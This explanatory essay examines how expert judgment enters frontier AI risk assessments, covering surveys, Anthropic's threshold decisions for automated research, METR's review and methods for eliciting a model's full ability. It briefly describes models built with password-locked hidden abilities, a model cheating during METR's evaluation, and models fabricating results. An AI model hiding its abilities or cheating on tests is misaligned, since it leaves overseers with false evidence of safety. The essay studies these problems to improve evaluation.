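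The average is about 58%, which is at least 12 percentage points away from what any of the experts believed. They agreed about what the model could do in the test but disagreed about what this showed, and more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't resolve that disagreement. It would be better to measure how much a model helps people with realistic work, as the organizers recommend.

Discussion may have widened the gap between the groups. On the easiest puzzle, everyone ended up between 25% and 30%. On the second, after a single round of discussion, group A's initial estimates were 35% to 55%, while group B's were 30% or below. The groups may have persuaded themselves of different things, or they may have disagreed from the start about harder puzzles. There were too few people to tell which. An organizer who had used only one group would have reported a much narrower range.

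SaferAI's later study of nine scenarios was more ambitious. Murray and colleagues calculated the expected yearly loss from each type of attack by multiplying four quantities:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four estimates is twice the correct value, their product is 16 times the correct value.

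The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each was asked for up to 50 estimates about one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. They also differed in how well they recognized their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimates are far from everyone else's should arguably give wider ranges, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was only a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

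Nine people could not do this for every scenario, so for the other eight the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. Nobody knows whose estimates were closer to the truth. A regulator should be especially careful with the model's estimates, because an AI model was helping to judge how dangerous AI models are, and it estimated less risk than the humans did.

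Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Their risk models can still help people find which assumption matters most and which factor explains a disagreement about the total. This makes the risk models more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for deciding whether an AI model is safe. They also describe AI as it was in late 2025, and attackers now have access to more capable AI models.

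A much bigger panel doesn't solve these problems. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% on average, assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions. The 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only uncertainty about the panel's average, which shrinks as more people join even if they all share a mistake. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

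Combining such answers is a simple way to check them. Even with practical precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 70%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance implied by the answers is lower, but it would be worth asking the experts whether they believe it.

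### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose a panel with an excellent forecasting record estimated the yearly chance of an AI-assisted blackout at 1 in 10,000. The developer would still not know whether to release the model, because that also depends on how much good the model would do, who would be hurt, and whether those people had any say. The panel's forecasting record gives it no authority on those questions.

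Value judgments can also enter an estimate unnoticed. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent puts the value of a life at $100,000, while American government agencies typically use more than $10 million. One expert might have pictured mass death and another a financial crash, but their answers went into the same average. A developer who plans around the 58% average from SaferAI's pilot, rather than group A's 70%, is also making a value judgment about whether too much caution or too little would be worse.

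A safety case needs an acceptable level of risk to compare its evidence with, and DeepMind's did not set one. DeepMind listed unresolved objections but maintained that its conclusion would hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risk acceptable, and noted that it neither estimated that risk nor explained why anyone should accept it. Feakins and colleagues regard setting an acceptable level as a normal part of the risk management on which a safety case rests.

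In aviation and nuclear power, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable. The FAA publishes its proposed rules for comment before deciding how improbable a catastrophic failure must be. Congress requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of the public. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of being killed in an accident. In Britain, the inspector who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the government's safety regulator publish guidance on how much risk was tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, proposing an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. Experts did much of the calculation in each country, but they worked for bodies accountable to elected governments.

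In AI, developers mostly decide for themselves how to assess risk and how much of it is acceptable. Sixteen of them signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and several companies have since published their own safety frameworks. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also call for risk assessment but leave most of the method open. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and has companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Legislators have been more specific about severity. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. None of these laws sets a limit on how likely such an incident is allowed to be.

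It is reasonable to argue for leaving the decision to developers, because they know their models best and can revise a limit in weeks when a legislature might take years. A legal limit might also be impossible to enforce, since SaferAI's own researchers don't think their estimates are ready for decisions. If the law required a probability below one in a million, companies would probably find someone willing to give them an estimate that low.

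The argument from speed applies to limits on a model's abilities, which go out of date quickly, but not necessarily to limits on harm. The FAA has kept its one-in-a-billion limit for decades, even though aircraft have changed greatly. The difficulty of measurement is a more serious objection, but it applies just as much to limits that companies set for themselves.

One argument for public authority over acceptable risk is that a developer that sets its own limit profits from a release while other people bear much of the possible harm. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the danger. DeepMind seems to accept part of this argument, since it says society should decide what counts as severe.

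Only a public authority can control the total risk from all developers. If ten developers each accept a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is about 10%, even though each company has kept to a strict limit. Aviation regulators dealt with the same problem by setting a total acceptable risk for the whole aircraft and dividing it among the possible failures.

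Some people would reject any numerical limit for the worst outcomes. Jackson and colleagues trace this view to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright instead of managing the risk. A government could combine the two approaches by banning some uses and setting limits for the rest.

Officials can hold public authority over safety without designing the tests. British safety regulation generally sets a goal and leaves the company to show how it will meet that goal, which gives developers much of the flexibility they want. Until the estimates improve, a government could define severe harm and require each developer to publish how much risk it is accepting and the name of the person who accepted it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) would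 also have that person write down what they don't understand about the system and whether it matters.

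## Judging whether a model has a dangerous capability

Once a developer has listed the routes to harm, it has to show that its model can't follow them. In the blackout example, this is the claim that the model lacks ability X. Developers have usually supported this claim by showing that the model fails tasks easier than the real attack. If the model passes those tasks, the developer loses that evidence of safety, but the model may still lack the dangerous ability.

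Models now pass many of these tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company says requires stronger protections. A model would reach this threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company feared that such a model could speed up AI progress until safety work couldn't keep up.

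In the system card published with Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that the model had "saturated" most of the automated tests, meaning that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule the ability out. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of an expert's work, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with a new set of tools. On a suite of research tasks, the model scored 0.613 against a threshold of 0.6. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the suite's designer had set that threshold by judgment, so even the measured result depended partly on an opinion.

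The same thing was happening in biology, where Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to cross the lower warning line on all six short computational biology tasks. For another set of questions, about creative biology, Anthropic couldn't say what a passing score would be.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic had little left to learn from its automated tests of Opus 4.6, so it asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model and gives it access to those tools). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at one in a million had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%.

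Eleven people chose the lowest answer, three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted all five who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to do so, because several of them had made other statements that didn't fit those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The *Risk Report* states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

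That summary was inaccurate. METR reviewed this part of the *Risk Report* with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question in a way that put the model below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had counted an answer that pointed toward danger as evidence against it. METR described the error as miscounting a missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

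Anthropic had been more open in the system card, where it published the first answers and admitted that it had set no pass mark for the survey in advance. It said the model was in a "gray zone" where the margin to the threshold was unclear. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

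### Why "below 50%" cannot support "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". But METR points out that the staff's answers are consistent with any chance between 0% and 50% that the model could be made into a replacement. Asking more people the same question wouldn't narrow that range, because even if 1,600 employees all answered "below 50%", their average estimate could still be 49%.

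Multiplying the answers like the odds of separate coin tosses would also be wrong, because the 16 people were all estimating the chance of one event. Half multiplied by itself 16 times is about 1 in 65,000, which sounds reassuring, but a mistaken belief they shared about the model would make all their estimates wrong.

The survey doesn't even establish what Anthropic's staff as a whole believed. Suppose the company had picked 16 people at random and all of them had said no without any follow-up. If 17% of the staff actually thought the answer was yes, a sample of 16 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty:

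(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

One possible defense of "very low" is that it describes the chance of a catastrophe, and a model could have the ability without causing one. If the chance of the ability were 40% and the chance of a catastrophe given the ability were 1%, the overall risk would be 0.4%. But Anthropic instead attributed the low risk to the model's limited capabilities, and said it had no agreed figure for how likely a catastrophe would be once AI could automate research. A better defense is that replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole research department, which is what worried Anthropic most. However, a model could speed up research considerably without automating all of it.

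### METR's objections and its agreement

METR also argued that progress could still become dramatically faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. METR rated this a "significant" issue, meaning that it created real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion. It gave the same rating to the missing low answers and to Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Anthropic gave no argument for this assumption, though METR thinks it is probably correct.

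It also doubted that the staff were well calibrated, because it had seen experienced developers misjudge how AI affected their own speed. It was especially skeptical of staff guesses about how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools. Some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

The wording of the survey was hardly neutral, though METR considered this a minor issue. The title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of protection, and the introduction told employees that their answers were a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard,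 but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The follow-up would have been a problem even without any pressure, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied danger. Someone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" would have had no chance to correct the mistake. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have taken perhaps a day longer.

Despite this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original *Risk Report*.

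METR's evidence is better than the survey because people with no stake in the answer had a chance to notice if the model was more capable than Anthropic thought. But much of it arrived after the model's release, so it couldn't have justified the decision to release. Outsiders also can't provide such evidence about a model that the company keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has such a model, apparently more powerful than its best public model of the time.

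METR proposed easy fixes to the survey. Anthropic could add an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people enter any percentage. It could survey more people, use neutral wording, and report how long each person had used the model and with what access. METR also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

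A developer could also score the forecasts. The survey covered three months, so by the middle of May someone could have checked whether a team had managed to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement, though this would be informative only if a team had tried. The developer could make the attempt itself, as an experiment. It could give the model the projects it would have given its next few recruits, give similar projects to real recruits, and have someone grade the results without knowing who did which. The company is well placed to run this experiment, and the results would be much better evidence than staff opinion.

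### How Anthropic now defines the threshold

Later in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the reference to an entry-level researcher from the threshold. The company revised the new wording in April and again in July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can cross the threshold in two ways. One is substitution, meaning that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

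The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate that AI developers sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly have caused much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

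Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

| Part of the threshold | What Anthropic can measure | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Models could replace all research staff | Success on real research problems | Whether those problems cover the whole job |
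| Cost within a factor of five | Computing bills and salaries | How much human supervision to include |
| Progress at double the rate | Test scores over time, converted to a common scale | What the rate would have been without AI |
| Automation caused it | Headcount, computing power, the share of code that AI writes | How much of the speedup each one explains |
| More acceleration is likely | The trend so far | Whether it will continue |

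The July revision settled a case that had caused confusion. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools doubled it, restoring the old rate. The threshold would not be crossed, even though half the progress depended on AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. That choice is coherent, but it relies on whatever is slowing progress to keep doing so. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

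### What replaced the survey

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it surveyed 18 employees, according to an online summary, *Autonomy Threat Models* by hugobowne. The model outperformed the best humans on every automated research task, so those tests were no more useful than before. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

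That decision depended heavily on a judgment about causes. Mythos Preview's abilities had risen faster than the earlier trend, which by itself would count toward the threshold. Anthropic attributed the rise to advances by human researchers rather than AI, as hugobowne notes in *Section 2*. The same measurements would have been more alarming if Anthropic had attributed more of the rise to AI.

In its next assessments, Anthropic used more specific evidence. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes five worked examples of the model falling short of human researchers, for instance by fabricating something, ignoring a correction or skipping a quick check. A reader can dispute an example more easily than an opinion. But five examples don't show how often the model fails, and junior researchers make mistakes too.

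In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. This sounds more confident than the "gray zone" Anthropic described in February, although the July model was more capable. The standard had also changed, from whether a model could replace one junior researcher to whether it could replace the entire research staff.

The August 2026 risk report introduced a better measurement, a test called CoBench. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the model has to find the underlying causes of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that somebody eventually solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

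CoBench is an improvement on the survey because the problems are real and the answers are known. The company can also run it again on the next model and see how much closer it has come. But the 85% is another judgment that is difficult to check. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so a score of 62.8% doesn't mean that Model 2 can solve only 62.8% of the problems Anthropic's researchers face. The test also gives the model a problem that someone already thought worth solving, while senior researchers spend much of their time deciding what to work on.

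Other parts of the August report still relied heavily on opinion. Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, reported that Anthropic had lost some confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests were saturating. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from a single interviewee, according to Mowshowitz.

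### Measuring work and measuring help

A developer could also keep records of its researchers' everyday work. These records might show that AI agents finished 40% of their assigned research tasks without help, up from 20% six months earlier, and that they were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing complicated code.

A reader would learn much more from such figures than from "below 50%", including how fast the agents were improving and which parts of the job they still couldn't do. The main weakness is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate the improvement if researchers trust the agents more each month and give them harder work, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. The developer could separate these effects by giving the agents a random sample of tasks, including some that no researcher would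 have chosen to delegate.

For biological weapons, controlled trials can directly measure what matters, which is how much a model helps a person. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* describes a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. The first group scored 25% on average and the second 63%. Anthropic reports this as a 2.53-fold improvement, below its threshold of 2.8-fold.

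The result fell below the line, but not clearly. Anthropic gives the second group's score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, so the improvement could have been between 2.0-fold and 3.0-fold if the control group's 25% is treated as exact. Everyone in the trial also made at least one critical error. Anthropic considered all its evidence and still applied stronger protections to Opus 4, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. This seems a good use of judgment because it added caution when the measurement was ambiguous, whereas in the staff survey the company had relied on judgment for reassurance.

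Expert judgment can also change the threshold for concern. In a second trial, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. It had originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign, but lowered that number to 1.8 after consulting experts. The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, but a later model could now help users more without triggering the warning. Users of the older Opus 4.5 had averaged only 5.6, perhaps because they had four days instead of three.

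Writing a plan is also different from carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't prove they gave no help, and today's models are considerably more capable. Such trials take months, so their results may always describe models that users have already replaced.

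### From a score to the threshold

Even a perfect measurement of what agents can do wouldn't show how much faster AI is progressing. Suppose agents instantly did 40% of a project's work and people did the rest at their usual pace. The project would take 60% as long, making it about 1.67 times as fast. A developer whose agents succeed at 40% of the tasks they receive can't assume the same speedup, because that figure is a success rate on selected tasks, not a share of all the work. Someone would have to judge how the success rate relates to the share of work.

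Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same amount either, because they run out of good ideas or have to wait for computing power. Anthropic argued in April that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity wouldn't double the rate of progress. A simple formula shows what this assumes:

speedup in progress = (gain in productivity)ᵃ

The exponent a describes how quickly returns diminish. If it is 0.5, a fourfold gain in productivity doubles the rate of progress. At 0.4, progress is 1.7 times as fast and the model stays below the threshold, but at 0.6, progress is 2.3 times as fast. So Anthropic is in effect claiming that the exponent is less than one half. The fourfold gain is uncertain too, especially if it comes from employees' impressions of their own work.

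A developer could publish its estimate of that exponent, with a range and its reasons, and say which value would change its conclusion. Economists who study research productivity could then challenge the estimate without access to the model. They would have little to challenge if the developer said only that its staff believe the threshold is still some way off.

The arithmetic also assumes that the test scores reflect what the model can do, but scores can depend on the tools the model is given. Opus 4.6's 427-fold speedup was more than double what it achieved with Anthropic's standard tools.

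## Judging whether testing brought out a model's full ability

Anthropic knew about the better tools for Opus 4.6 because it had tried them. A developer also has to judge how much more a user could get from a model by using methods the testers didn't try. The third claim in the blackout example, that the tests brought out the model's full ability, depends on this judgment.

### Stating the claim precisely

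The claim that testing brought out a model's full ability is almost always false if taken literally, because someone with enough time and money could probably improve the result a little. A developer can defend the narrower claim that no user with stated resources could, within a stated period, get substantially more from the model than the testers did. For example, it might claim that over the next six months, no criminal group with five programmers and $100,000 could raise the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by more than 10 percentage points.

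A security company could refute that by getting 15 points for $50,000, but it couldn't refute a statement that the developer "thoroughly elicited the model's capabilities", because that doesn't specify who the user is or how long they have. An amateur with a subscription will get less from a model than an intelligence service with its own data center. A claim that is true at release may also be false a year later, when computing is cheaper and people have shared better tools.

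The resources should include skill and access as well as money, since someone who has the model's weights can train it further. Britain's AI Security Institute already distinguishes attackers by their technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing power in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

People can easily overestimate how much money an attacker needs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) let models use up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on each attempt at a hacking task. Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. The average attempt cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because testers have to repeat many tasks many times, while an attacker may care about only one target.

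AISI's partner in that work, a company called Irregular, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and a model succeeds in only 4 of 100, each success costs $250. A criminal could easily afford that, though the 96 failures might alert the victim.

### Measuring the gains from more effort

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability a capable user could bring out. Testers can measure much of it by putting in more effort and seeing how far the score rises.

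**Prompts and tools.** Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. This excludes attempts affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. One scaffold had different tools, which may explain some of the difference. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds.

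METR found almost no difference in a similar comparison. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their models. In repeated resampling of the results, Anthropic's tool outperformed METR's scaffolds 50.7% of the time, and OpenAI's did so 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

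Both studies included ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. ReAct did as well as Anthropic's tool on METR's software tasks, but on Starace's harder ones Opus did much worse with ReAct than with the structured scaffolds. So testers shouldn't assume that a scaffold good enough for one kind of task is good enough for another.

The gap can be even wider when testers make little effort. Starace cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

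In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than usual. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
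|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
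| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two columns of gains overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The mathematics result is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems, and the 11.7-point gain amounts to less than one and a half problems. Larger budgets raised scores on the software tests only a little, probably because testers already allow large budgets for them.

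Repeated answers help more when the user can recognize a correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the models found out whether they were right and 9.3 when they didn't. Even 9.3 is a high estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model knew which. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a virus might not find out for weeks. The same test could therefore overstate what that person would gain.

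In cybersecurity, models can complete much longer tasks when given larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, and the newest tested came out in April 2026, so the gain may be larger for today's models.

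Prompting sometimes misses an ability that training would reveal. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models with hidden abilities that a password would unlock, then tried to bring out those abilities without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training worked for the models that were hardest to unlock. Training can also fail. Redwood Research points out that a model might do better with its own, inhuman strategies than by imitating human examples, or might need more examples than the testers have.

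### Checking whether the gains level off

If a score is still rising when testers stop, they have found only a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is rising at the end:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in token budget, and anything below 1 is treated as weak. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 41% with 50 million, its growth is 1 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 3.3 points, so the score hasn't leveled off.

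By this measure, all ten models that tried AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. In an earlier AISI test, about 8% of the puzzles were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On the medical questions, all six models had leveled off within the usual budget. A developer could therefore make a much better case that it had measured a model's full ability to answer those medical questions than its full ability to hack.

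A rising curve can still be useful because it may be predictable. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. If each doubling adds 3 points, an attacker with 16 times the testers' budget (four doublings) could expect about 12 more points, at roughly $160 per attempt at AISI's prices. Someone would have to judge that the trend continues that far, but the estimate would be better than a guess.

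A model may not have shown its full ability even if its score stops rising with a larger token budget, because a time limit or a poor method of summarizing earlier work can stop it from using the extra tokens. In METR's study, raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result, but METR tried this with only one scaffold.

Tests with small token budgets are especially misleading for long tasks. AISI's simulated attack on a company's network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Blacking out a power grid would probably take much longer. A low score on a task that long could mean that the model lacked the ability or that the testers stopped too soon.

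### Using a second team

A developer can also ask another team to test the model separately. If the second team gets a higher score on the same tasks, the difference directly measures part of the elicitation gap. If it does no better, the developer has some evidence that the first team didn't miss anything easy.

The teams need to be reasonably independent. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model called "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool for outside assessors. According to METR (2026), it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

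A setup guide can save outsiders from wasting weeks on technical faults, but it may also lead them to repeat the developer's mistakes. The developer could ask them to work without the guide first and then with it. The developer and the outside team should also agree on what counts as success. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, so two teams could get different scores from identical behavior.

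### What remains to be judged

Even after all these tests, testers will have tried only the methods they know and have the resources to use. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons, and less on the others. METR treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds. A government that wanted to use a model to attack a power grid could assign a large team to this kind of tuning for years.

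Some very expensive tests exist. AISI describes one by the research organization Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. That is 20 times the 50 million tokens per attempt that AISI allowed in its March 2026 hacking tests, so allowing that many on hundreds of tasks would be expensive.

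Nobody can test a model with elicitation techniques that haven't been invented, but past techniques give some idea of how much future ones might add. AISI wrote in 2025 that elicitation could improve performance about as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computation. The next technique could be better or worse than past ones, though, and METR doubts that a company's staff can judge how much better tools would improve a model. The staff's estimate should therefore be specific enough to check against later results.

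### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Its rules on elicitation, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require companies that sign the code to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to reduce the risk that their tests understate a model's ability. These companies must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, and test the model with tools like those it will have in normal use.

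Under the code, testers also need adequate staff, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and enough computing power for long and repeated attempts. Engineers should look for software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. At least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

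A company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin that allows for tests that may not have brought out the model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. It must report the margin to the EU's AI Office, along with how it elicited the model's abilities and what would undermine its conclusion. It must generally update the report on its most capable model every six months, and sooner if, for example, new tools or more computation materially change what the model can do.

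These rules cover much of the precise claim by requiring a company to consider particular attackers and to reassess after a limited time. But the company chooses the attackers, and the code doesn't set how large the margin should be. The AI Office gets the full report, while the public may see only a summary.

### What developers disclose

Developers already publish some of this information in system cards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the EU code. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests and the results of five attempts in some of its weapons tests.

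A system card can also disclose the effort setting used in testing. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, reports that most of the coding scores for Claude Fable 5 were averages of five trials at the "max" effort setting. Anthropic explained in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for the model that Fable 5 had done best on one test at "high" effort, a lower setting, so testers need to try several settings to find the best one.

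Averages can also hide how much a persistent user could achieve. If a model succeeds in 20% of trials, and each trial is independent, the chance of at least one success in five is about 67%:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Safeguards can lower a score as well. On one coding test, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a refusal, and the less capable Opus 4.8 took over partway through those trials. To learn what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards, a developer has to test a version without them. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The normal model refused. A version trained only to be helpful tried and fell well short, which is much better evidence of the model's ability than a refusal.

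AISI wants evaluators to disclose every limit they set on tokens, turns, time and spending. Publishing the score at several budgets would also help, because readers could then see whether it was still rising at the largest budget.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 on a hacking test, and the developer's threshold for concern is 50. Its experts judge that a capable user could get 10 more points within six months, for a total of 40. The argument fails if the true gap exceeds 20:

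largest tolerable gap = threshold − measured score = 50 − 30 = 20

The experts could therefore underestimate the gap by half without changing the conclusion.

The developer can check this judgment against its older models. For three of them, it compares the score at release with the best score anyone could get from the same model six months later. The gaps are 5, 8 and 22 points. The average is just under 12, so the experts' estimate of 10 looks reasonable. But a gap of 22 would bring the new model's score to 52, above the threshold.

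The developer should find out what caused the gap of 22. If its testers used too small a token budget and have since corrected this, that case may deserve less weight. If someone invented a scaffold that nobody expected, a similar gap could occur again. The developer should also check what its experts predicted for each of the three models. If they predicted 10 for all three, they failed to anticipate the only gap that mattered.

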